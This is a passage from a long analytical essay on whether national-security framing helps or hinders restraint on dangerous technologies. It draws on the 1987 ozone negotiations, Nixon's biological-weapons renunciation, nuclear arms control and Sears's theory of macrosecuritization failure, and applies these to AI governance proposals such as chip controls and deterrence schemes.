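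Reagan's reasons for overruling most of his agencies are still uncertain. Benedick later mainly credited Shultz's personal interventions, and Whitehead sent the White House a summary of State's case on the evening of June 18. The National Security Archive also cites the economists' study and the hearings on the Iran-Contra scandal, which had weakened conservatives in the administration. According to TIME, Shultz suggested to documentary makers that Reagan's skin-cancer surgery and love of the outdoors helped him understand the danger. The diary entry shows only that Reagan was undecided six days before he chose.

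State and EPA had the advantage of starting first. By June they had spent six months persuading other governments to accept their plan, and West Germany and Japan had begun asking whether the United States was changing its position. The sceptics therefore had to justify a public retreat, which is harder than objecting to a first draft. Policy ownership helped State and EPA in this way, but it did not prevent other civilian agencies from challenging them, and they needed the president to defeat that challenge.

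### What the Defense Department and the National Security Council did

The State Department's official documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLI, Global Issues II* (Poster and Howard), includes the options memo and files ozone under "non-military issues". The Defense Department still had a say in the policy. Its deputy secretary, William Taft, attended the May 20 meeting in place of Secretary Caspar Weinberger, and the June memo lists the department's preference on three of the ten questions.

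Defense agreed with State and EPA on the conditions for the treaty to take effect. It accepted an automatic first cut for every chemical except CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics and metal. It wanted CFC-113 left out because some military uses had no available substitute. It also wanted the second cut to depend on a vote. Reagan included CFC-113 in both cuts. The armed forces did better on halons, which are used to put out fires. The State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* had already proposed freezing halons without reducing them, because of their defence uses.

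Defense acted much like Commerce, as a department with users to protect. Its request would have weakened the treaty slightly, but in the positions the council listed, it neither asked to lead the talks nor described ozone loss as a threat to the country's defences.

The National Security Council played a smaller part, and the little it did helped the treaty. The papers for the May meeting, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), list its executive secretary, Grant Green, among the "additional attendees". Negroponte told Shultz that the council's staff agreed with the plan to write to Meese, and Benedick counted them as leaning towards State and EPA. The June options memo attributes no preference to them.

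The Law of the Sea treaty, which Reagan refused to sign, is a useful contrast. It too was a United Nations agreement with large economic effects, but it also affected where navies could sail. The State Department's *Preface* to the same volume says that the decision took a year and a half of work by the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Defense and several civilian departments. The State Department's *Persons* list includes a vice admiral who represented the Pentagon on the subject. Security agencies could therefore play a large part in a global negotiation when they saw a military interest in it.

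State Department historians chose the papers in the volume, so it may cover State's work more fully than the Pentagon's. This is less of a concern with the June memo, because the council's staff prepared it for Reagan, who used it to make his decision.

### A classified environmental decision

The options memo carried no classification marking, but the White House classified the instructions that came out of it. Nancy Risque (1987), who managed Cabinet business, explained why to Reagan on June 25 in *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum*. She told him that council members considered confidentiality vital in the last stage of the negotiations. Congress, environmental groups and other countries would be watching the American position closely.

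The White House also wanted the negotiators to report their results in secret. *Recommended Telephone Call* (1987), the White House's notes for a call by Howard Baker, Reagan's chief of staff, advised him to have the reports sent through classified channels. The National Security Archive believes the staff wanted to keep the Cabinet quarrel out of the press. Benedick suggested that the White House also wanted to spare Hodel's group further embarrassment.

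This secrecy was an ordinary part of bargaining, like a house buyer hiding the highest price she would pay, though secrecy can be an extraordinary measure. The secret was mainly percentages, dates and voting rules, and it lost most of its value once governments signed a treaty in September. In the classified memo itself, the White House (1987) presented the negotiation as part of an effort to adopt "sound environmental policies".

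The memo's fifteen recipients included the secretaries of defence, commerce, agriculture and education and the head of EPA, but not the director of central intelligence. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI went to the heads of the CIA and the FBI but not to the commerce secretary. A classification stamp is therefore a poor test of whether a government has securitized an issue, and the list of recipients is a better one.

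At Risque's suggestion, Reagan also made a late addition to his instructions, telling the delegation that countries "well above a majority" of the major producers and consumers should join before the treaty took effect. Risque worried that a few countries outside the treaty could undo the efforts of its members. But the condition also gave large producers more power to delay the treaty by staying out. A July 16 letter from Whitehead to Baker shows that the State Department (1987) expected the next draft to require that countries with 60 percent of world production and consumption join, and planned to ask for more than 80 percent. The final treaty required countries with two-thirds of consumption to join.

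### Environment ministries and the United Nations

Environment officials were also prominent among the other participants. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), led by the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, convened the talks. The delegation's report, the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986), lists 25 governments at the first round in December 1986, along with the European Commission and five intergovernmental organizations, none of them military.

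In Britain the environment department handled the issue. William Waldegrave, one of its ministers, told Parliament that he had represented the country on March 19, when the European Community's environment ministers discussed their stance on CFCs (Hansard, 1987). In June the department also answered questions in Parliament about the country's panel of ozone scientists (Hansard, 1987). The ministers' calendar could affect the whole negotiation. In December the European side had asked to put off the February round until April because its council would not meet until March.

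The American report identifies the Soviet delegate Vladimir Zakharov as a vice-chairman of the talks but does not say which agency he worked for. His delegation's recorded positions concerned the treaty and its procedure. The Soviets proposed exempting developing countries completely, wanted to wait for UNEP's governing council to clarify which chemicals were under discussion, and withheld approval of the final report because there was no Russian version.

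The disagreements cut across Cold War alliances. When Tolba gathered a small group of delegation heads in Brussels on June 29 and 30, Canada, Norway and New Zealand openly supported most of the American proposals. The European Commission's spokesman resisted, and Whitehead thought this encouraged Japan and the Soviet Union to resist as well. Belgium and Denmark quietly helped the Americans from inside the European delegation.

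American diplomats lobbied these governments through their embassies, and Shultz credited ambassadors and senior officials with helping to change policy in many countries. The lobbying continued after the signing. In *Cable State 319737* (1987), the State Department told all diplomatic posts to urge their host governments to join the protocol before the end of 1988.

The European record is a reason not to give environmental leadership of ozone policy too much credit, because environment officials could lead the talks and still be under instructions to concede very little. The Community's environment ministers had discussed its stance in March, but in late June its spokesman was still one of the main obstacles to a 30 percent cut. Industry ministries may have influenced that stance, as Interior and Commerce tried to influence the American one.

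## The view that security framing defeats restraint

Those who think security framing defeats restraint argue that supporters of limits sometimes win in ordinary politics, as State and EPA did in June 1987, but have far less chance once a government treats a technology as a matter of national survival. They can accept that keeping a technology away from security agencies does not guarantee restraint, since some environment officials resisted cuts to CFCs. The argument draws on Wæver's general case against security language and on a theory by the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears about why great powers fail to act together against dangers to everyone.

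### Wæver's case against security language

Wæver's first concern was that the leaders who claim special powers by invoking security also decide how far those powers extend. He compared challenging such leaders to playing a game against an opponent who can change the rules at any time.

Urgency strengthens leaders' position. In Wæver's account, a security problem is one that could destroy the political order, so leaders must deal with it before anything else. This rules out the trade-offs that make up most of legislators' work on hazards such as air pollution. Wæver took this logic from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who argued that the decision to fight is political, but that once the fighting starts, each side has reason to use everything it has because the other may do the same. Wæver thought that contests in other fields, such as economics, could escalate in the same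 way without any shooting.

Security framing also harms debate. Wæver wrote that in Cold War Western Europe, security set the limits of what counted as loyal and serious in relation to NATO. *Securitization, Technology and Transformation of Warfare*, a project description from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, adds that security decisions often move into informal routines, networks and bureaucracies that the public cannot see.

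As Hansen explains, the Copenhagen School called desecuritization the preferred "long-range option" and treated each use of security language as a choice for which someone is responsible. It did not conclude that governments should never securitize an issue. E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security*, an essay on the theory, objects that the school settled the question in advance by declaring desecuritization "preferable in the abstract". The objection matters here because a preference for desecuritization is not evidence that security framing defeats restraint. Wæver's main example was communist governments suppressing dissent, which reveals little about when states limit dangerous technologies.

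### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

Sears looked for evidence in the history of such technologies. In his doctoral dissertation, which he finished shortly before he died in March 2023, he asked why states fail to mobilize against dangers that could kill everyone.

He defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action that offers hope of survival, but states then do too little to reduce the danger. No world government can decide on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on the great powers. They can accept limits together if they agree that the danger threatens everyone, but each puts its own power first if they fear one another more.

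The narrative of humanity securitization, which calls for cooperation, mutual restraint and some limits on sovereignty, competes with that of national securitization, which calls for military strength, deterrence and a favourable balance of power. Buzan and Wæver had already suggested why the national narrative has an advantage: states easily come to see each other as threats, while it is harder to win an audience for claims on a larger scale.

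Sears named three conditions that influence which narrative prevails:

- the stability of the distribution of power, since a state that expects to gain or lose ground has more reason to worry about its rivals
- the power and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade the government, such as scientists or the armed forces
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threats they face

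He examined ten attempts at macrosecuritization. Four succeeded at least in part: those on the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the planet). The six that failed concerned international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign over a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. He studied three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

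Atomic energy fits the theory well. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some wanted a world government. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission. It would have put dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each position made sense for a government that saw the other side as the main danger, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

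### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why states adopted the bomb and then kept it. The explanation is partly about timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, institutions had grown up around the weapons, which had become difficult and costly to eliminate. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know enough about its effects to see why they should control it.

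The other part concerns who benefits and who bears the risk. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but far more destructive if deterrence fails. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The chance of failure is then about 4 percent over a four-year presidential term and about 63 percent over a century. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the danger to the next, which then faces the same choice.

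Voters do little to change this. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought there was a sizeable chance that a nuclear war would kill them, yet most did not name nuclear war among their country's biggest problems. The sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people saw it as a worry for the distant future and something they could do nothing about.

AI could follow the same path if each new model seems to add only a little risk. The comparison depends on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, lasts as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. A transition risk ends once the world has come through a dangerous change. Many people think of superintelligence as a transition risk, because the danger would pass once developers had made it reliably safe. The comparison with the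 bomb is stronger if safety turns out to be a continuing task that developers could fail at in any year.

Lock-in makes early national securitization more serious because a later return to ordinary politics may not undo its effects. But lock-in does not require a rival, since people have reason to keep any technology that benefits them now and harms others later. CFCs were such a technology, and governments still gave them up.

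### The argument applied to AI

Sears completed his work on AI before the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. His theory obviously applies to *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence could arrive within a decade, called it a matter of national security, and argued that the United States must stay ahead of China.

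Aschenbrenner presented this as realism. Critics who use securitization theory reply that such an essay helps create the situation it describes. A persuasive claim that AI is a contest for survival makes officials more likely to treat it as one. They may then race against a rival that is not racing, which would give that rival a reason to start.

Aschenbrenner also hoped that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work at the critical moment. His critics doubt that a government can justify a vast effort as a matter of survival and then announce that it is far enough ahead to slow down, and this may be the most important point of disagreement. He likened his circle to the physicists Leo Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. The comparison also supports his critics, because Szilard and Oppenheimer helped bring about the atomic bomb and later failed to get it under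 international control.

According to these critics, security framing does the most harm to the most ambitious forms of restraint, such as an international pause or a single shared project. Technical standards and safety tests need no security claim, although a government in a hurry may neglect them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how security framing removes the room for compromise. Legislators can normally choose among several legitimate policies, such as phasing in a licensing rule for frontier models or applying it only to the largest developers. Security framing turns this choice into a yes-or-no question about national survival, which makes "no regulation" look like the safe answer.

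A more moderate version of the argument accepts that some AI capabilities are security matters but objects to treating all AI progress as a security matter. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. On this argument, American officials focused too much on DeepSeek's nationality and missed a chance to establish a norm on whether companies of any nationality should make models above a certain level of capability available for download.

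The moderate version is also more consistent with the work of Guo and Zhang, who argue that the impulse to securitize AI is global but local institutions determine what governments do about it. If they are right, security framing may defeat restraint in one country and have little effect in another.

### Four steps to test

The argument depends on four causal steps. Each of them could turn out to be false.

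| Step | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival becomes the threat | Officials care more about who builds a dangerous model than about what it can do | They apply the same standards to domestic and foreign models |
| Speed becomes safety | Officials treat delay as a danger in itself | They hold back a domestic model while a rival is close behind |
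| Dissent becomes disloyalty | Critics lose access, security clearances or influence | Critics keep their positions and can examine the evidence |
| Limits become concessions | Governments reject limits because a rival might gain | They accept limits first, or without the rival |

American policy on the hydrogen bomb went through something like all four. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build the weapon. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that renouncing the weapon publicly would damage the country's position abroad. By participants' accounts, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build one and, on hearing that they could, said that the United States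 had no choice. He announced his decision in January 1950. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges.

One episode cannot show that the framing caused the outcome. The Soviet Union really could build a hydrogen bomb, and Truman might have made the same decision even if nobody had called it a matter of survival.

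The fourth step, treating a limit as a concession to competitors, also occurs outside security policy. In the ozone dispute, the Interior Department wanted Europe and Japan to match the American aerosol ban first, although nobody regarded them as enemies. Reagan overruled the department. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence that security framing makes complaints about helping a rival harder to overcome, not just evidence that officials make them.

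### Few cases and disputed coding

The main methodological objection to Sears is that he had few cases and others could reasonably classify them differently. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute from a colleague at the University of Cambridge, gives two examples. Sears counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also left out anti-ballistic missile control, which Belfield considers an excellent example of cooperation between great powers.

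Moving biological weapons to the failures and adding missile defence as a success would barely change the totals, leaving four successes and seven failures. It would do more damage to the theory, because the Soviet programme suggests that great powers can agree in public without restraining themselves, and missile defence suggests that two rivals can limit a weapon even while each regards the other as its main threat.

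The ten cases also overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern climate change, so the ten cover only six dangers, and many of the same governments appear repeatedly. The reasoning may also be circular. If a researcher infers from the failure of cooperation that the national narrative prevailed, the narrative cannot then explain that failure.

The best reply is that Sears did not have to rely on the count. A detailed study can show, in order, who spoke of humanity, who spoke of the rival, which of them persuaded the leaders, and what the leaders then did. This evidence guards against circularity if the researcher uses speeches and memos written before the decision to establish which narrative was dominant. It can't show how often the pattern occurs, and so few technologies could threaten humanity that a large sample may never exist.

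Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also examined atomic control in the 1940s, along with climate talks from 1987 to 1992. They concluded that macrosecuritization is difficult because of how the state system treats time. Sovereign states assume that they will continue indefinitely. A claim that humanity's time may run out challenges that assumption, so officials come to see nuclear weapons and climate change as things the world can live with forever. On this account, an attempt to macrosecuritize a danger can fail even without a hostile rival. They also hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, whereas Sears counted two nuclear cases as at least partial successes.

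Climate change could support Sears in another way. E-IR's *A Well-Intentioned Curse* argues that presenting climate change as a security threat made it a matter of state politics and national interest, which hindered joint action. This is close to what Sears would predict, but governments were already struggling to agree on emissions for economic reasons.

### Whether securing humanity would work better

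Wæver and Sears agree that national securitization is dangerous but recommend different remedies. Wæver wanted issues to return to ordinary politics, while Sears wanted governments to keep thinking in terms of security but for humanity instead of the nation. In 1995 Wæver doubted that this was possible, arguing that the concept of security refers to the state and that no tradition of thought gives it a clear meaning on any other scale.

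Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, develop this doubt into a criticism of Sears, who had assumed that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. They worry that governments would apply national-security habits, including emergency powers and the division of the world into "us" and "them", to the whole planet. Someone would have to decide what humanity needs, and powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry's example of where this can lead is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they associate with worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. Joining security to risk could make such measures permanent, because there is always some future harm to prevent.

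Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, accepts much of Sears's argument about nuclear weapons but believes that states will protect humanity only if they see doing so as part of their own national security. They have good reason to see it that way, since a nuclear war could destroy them along with everyone else. He suggests that they resist this view because nuclear weapons have become part of how they see themselves. His remedy is "common security", in which rivals seek safety with each other instead of against each other. If Lewis-Jones is right, national-security framing does not always defeat restraint, and restraint may even depend on it. The effect of the framing would depend on whether officials count a catastrophe they would share with their rivals among the threats to the nation.

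## The view that security agencies can deliver restraint

Officials responsible for national security have sometimes limited their own country's weapons because they thought it would make the country safer. The clearest example is the American biological weapons programme. In 1969 the secretary of defence asked for a review of the programme, which the National Security Council ran. Most of President Richard Nixon's advisers recommended giving up the weapons, and he did so without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Security framing therefore does not always make limits look like concessions to a rival.

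Supporters of this view can argue that defence and intelligence officials know what a weapon is worth, and that a leader who gives one up on their advice is harder to accuse of weakness. Neither argument assumes that security agencies are cautious by nature.

### Nixon and biological weapons

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, requested the review in the spring of 1969. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an annotated list of government papers, he objected at a staff meeting to the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two separate programmes. Nixon later dropped the term, and treating the programmes separately made it easier to give up one and keep the other. On October 30 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, chaired a meeting on the review in the White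 House Situation Room. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list participants from State, Defense, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the arms control agency, among others.

In a summary for the meeting, National Security Council staff described germ weapons as cheap and extremely potent, but unreliable and hard to control. Lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". Retaliating with them would take too long, because the United States would first have to detect the attack and then wait for its own germs to infect the enemy. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. Weapons that only made people ill would help mainly in a first strike on a poor country that could not hit back. The stocks also decayed, and replacing the wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000. Laird's office recommended keeping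 only defensive research, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed. Only this option would also let the United States support a treaty that Britain had proposed in August.

On November 25, Kissinger set out Nixon's decision in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would renounce all biological weapons, lethal or not, and support the aims of the British draft. Its scientists could still study offensive uses when planning defences required it, an exception that a suspicious rival could read broadly. Time's *Defense* reported that Nixon had rebuffed the generals, who wanted to match the Soviet Union's capability.

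But Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation. Their supporters argued that responding in kind would force an attacker to fight in masks and protective clothing, as American troops would have to. Officials in the same review gave up only the weapons they thought useless, so the case is weak evidence that security agencies will give up something they value.

*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that the sacrifice may have been larger than it looked. Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. On this reading, Nixon wanted to mislead poorer countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having, so that they would not acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. The review adds that criticism of herbicide use in Vietnam gave Nixon a reason to want good publicity. His own account might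 have helped settle the matter, but the National Security Archive notes that neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in their memoirs.

The case is better evidence about who controls policy than about security language. Security agencies dominated the review, but their staff weighed military advantage against expense and political damage, as officials do in ordinary politics. Nobody had to claim that the country's survival was at stake. Wæver could accept all of this and still object to emergency thinking. The government also owned the weapons, so Nixon could end the programme by giving orders to his own departments. Private companies build frontier AI, and a president who wanted to stop them would need their consent or a law.

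### The treaty and the secret Soviet programme

The United States destroyed its stocks, and in April 1972 it joined Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspectors.

By then Soviet leaders had secretly decided to expand their own programme, which ran for some twenty years in breach of the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and traces it partly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and feared that Soviet biology was falling behind. Former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons, but knew that a military argument was the best way to get money for genetic research.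 His ally General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped working on germ weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told staff in the Soviet Union's secret laboratories that the American work continued. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officials knew this was false, but that exaggerating American strength helped them win support for new weapons.

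American intelligence may have made this worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history in which Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg argue that American operatives spread false stories of a secret American programme after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the United States was doing the same. If so, one part of the American security establishment undermined a limit that another part had recommended.

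Supporters of security-led restraint can reply that Nixon's decision did not depend on Soviet honesty. His advisers thought germ weapons would be useless for retaliation, so Soviet cheating gave the United States little reason to regret giving them up. The treaty did not create the Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s. It did give Western governments grounds for protest after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the deception. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the programme to stop, but the defence ministry kept its biological institutes closed to outsiders.

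This defends Nixon's choice well, but it does not show that security agencies can restrain both sides. Zilinskas explains that the Soviet programme was kept even more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Very few people knew enough to object. The treaty therefore gave Soviet officials a reason to hide the programme more carefully, and without inspections they could do so for years.

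### Limits on nuclear tests and missile defences

Nuclear arms control has limited some things that officials did value. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow weapons development, because testing moved underground.

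Missile defence is stronger evidence for this view. As the State Department recounts, Nixon's administration decided to deploy Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. But in 1972 Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, and a later agreement reduced this to one. The reasoning was that a defence would give the other side a motive to build more missiles to overwhelm it, so each country would be safer if both left themselves open to retaliation.

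Both governments could also check compliance from a distance to some extent. In a National Security Council discussion, Nixon called American verification capability a major new factor. Asked whether the Soviets could neutralize it, Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, replied, "Sure, very easily." He was too pessimistic in at least one respect, because in 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, and Soviet leaders eventually admitted the breach. A germ-weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant from above, which may help explain why Soviet cheating on biological weapons stayed hidden for so long.

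The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It depended on both rivals agreeing on why the limit helped them and being able to detect large violations. Satellites can reveal a large AI data centre, but not what its owners are training there.

### National measures that also protect others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain how a government concerned only with its own safety can still make other countries safer. They borrow Buzan and Wæver's idea that the linkage between national and global securitization can be positive or negative. It is positive when states face the same threat, so that one state's defence against it also helps the others, and negative when states regard each other as the threat.

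The main example for this view is a government that fears terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. It might order developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. People abroad would also be safer, because these measures would make it harder for terrorists to build such weapons. Other governments might then take similar steps, because they all want to keep private groups from gaining the means of mass violence. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks and to losing control of an advanced model.

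The linkage can be positive even when the motive is rivalry. Washington might require AI companies to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that China cannot copy them. Better protection would also keep the models from criminals and terrorists, but like secrecy, this protection would not in itself count as restraint. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, also doubts that secrecy would delay rivals for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports his conclusion that key ideas would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos and that rival teams would stay close behind.

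Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national action can come before international agreement because a government can mobilize its own agencies more easily than it can organize a negotiation. They say states first dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national reasons and only later negotiated the convention. The United States roughly fits this order, although Britain had already proposed a treaty when Nixon decided to end the American programme. The Soviet Union, by contrast, expanded its programme while negotiating the ban. National action can make an agreement easier to reach, but it does not ensure that other countries will follow.

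Proponents of this view also recognize that national securitization can speed up an AI race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. They think the result depends less on whether officials want to protect the nation or humanity than on how those officials describe the threat and which measures they choose. Officials have reasons to cooperate if they are worried about what AI can do, but they have reasons to hurry if they are worried about coming second.

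Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that, unlike reporting rules, a system to register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. This directly contradicts the critics of security framing, who think such framing does the most harm to the most ambitious limits. No AI case settles the disagreement, since no government has yet built such a system.

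### Deterrence and control of chips

Some recent proposals would use the tools of nuclear strategy to limit AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". As Hatz explains, they adapted it from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. If a state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals could attack the infrastructure its AI project depended on. The three argue that this shared vulnerability could deter any state from trying.

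In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under this proposal, a government would have to act before its rival succeeded, on uncertain evidence of how close the rival was. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list a pre-emptive strike on data centres among the worst possible results of national securitization, yet the proposal relies on the threat of such strikes to keep the peace. Seth Baum and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear history, suggesting that states could coexist by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure. If governments made both threats and meant them, an act of sabotage intended to prevent dominance could start a war.

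Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to make the United States more competitive and to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by securing chips and model weights. Neither aim would limit what the American government or American companies build. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) more clearly involves restraint. He modelled it on Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI developers to reduce the risks, and would share the benefits widely. They would support their rules by jointly using export controls, a familiar tool of national-security law, to restrict supplies of essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

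Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the bomb's spread. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like, and they expect rivals to reject any plan that locks in one country's lead.

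### Who benefits from security measures

In *Security and the Environment*, the political scientist Rita Floyd argues that securitization is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its consequences matter. She accepts that it may suspend ordinary democratic politics, but says only someone who values democratic decision-making above everything else must consider this always wrong. Her own highest value is human well-being, so in environmental policy she considers securitization permissible if people at large benefit, and wrong if the main beneficiaries are officials and elites.

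To identify the beneficiaries, Floyd compares what officials say with what they do. If their actions match their warnings, she infers that they meant to protect what they said was threatened. If they do little about the threat but gain funding or a new purpose, she infers that they acted for themselves. She puts the Clinton administration's talk of environmental security in the second group. She does not assume that desecuritization is an improvement, because under George W. Bush the same issues almost disappeared from the government's agenda.

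Nixon's renunciation does well by this standard, since it reduced a danger to people in many countries. Ovchinnikov's campaign does badly, because he invoked an American threat largely to get money for biology. But the test is easier to apply to past decisions than to current ones, whose consequences officials don't yet know. Inferences about motives are also uncertain, because an agency can gain money from a policy that protects the public, and a policy adopted sincerely can fail.

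Hobson and Corry worry that powerful states could pass off their own interests as humanity's, and good results alone may not answer that worry. They warn that a "global security elite" could run such measures and extend the existing hierarchy of states. They point out that people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization have often excluded others from it, and that liberal states have justified wars as protecting human life. The countries and companies that create the greatest risks may also not be the ones most exposed to them.

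A club of states that controls advanced chips could divide the world into privileged and excluded countries. Hatz notes that critics have long accused the nuclear regime of doing this. By Floyd's standard, such a club might be justified if it made people everywhere safer. Hobson and Corry would still object if its members alone decided what everyone else needed protection from.

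## The view that stakes decide and framing follows

A third view holds that security language has much less influence than either side supposes. Governments limit a technology when they would lose little by doing so and refuse when they would lose a lot, and those stakes shape which agency takes charge and how it describes the issue. Controls on CFCs were cheap, and the chemicals gave no country a decisive military advantage, so environment officials could handle them. AI may give such an advantage, so security officials would have taken an interest in it whatever anyone called it.

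The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, makes a similar argument about AI. It expects the most important decisions to come from within the United States and China, not from talks between them, and to follow "the cold calculus of national (and political) self-interest". It still sees value in talks that make both countries' AI systems safer and show each country what precautions the other takes.

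### The 1987 cost-benefit analysis

The best evidence for this view in the ozone case is *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), a May 15 memo by Thomas Moore, a member of Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. Moore used EPA's risk assessment to estimate how many skin cancer deaths the draft protocol would prevent among Americans who were already alive or would be born by 2075.

| Step | American deaths avoided | Benefit in 1987 dollars |
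|---|---|---|
| Freeze and automatic 20% cut | about 992,900 | $1,328 billion |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion |

The benefits are about $1.3 million per death avoided, after discounting for the years before each death would have occurred. Moore put the cost of the freeze and the first cut at no more than $13 billion, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 100 to 1. He said the ratio for the further cut was much smaller, but that this cut also appeared to be worth making. On his figures, its benefits would have exceeded any cost below $106 billion.

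A benefit-cost ratio of 100 to 1 leaves a lot of room for error. If Moore had overstated the deaths tenfold and understated the costs fivefold, the benefits would still have been twice the costs. He called his estimate a lower bound because it left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage other than to health. But he also assumed that people would not protect themselves, for example by staying out of the sun, which could have made the estimate too high.

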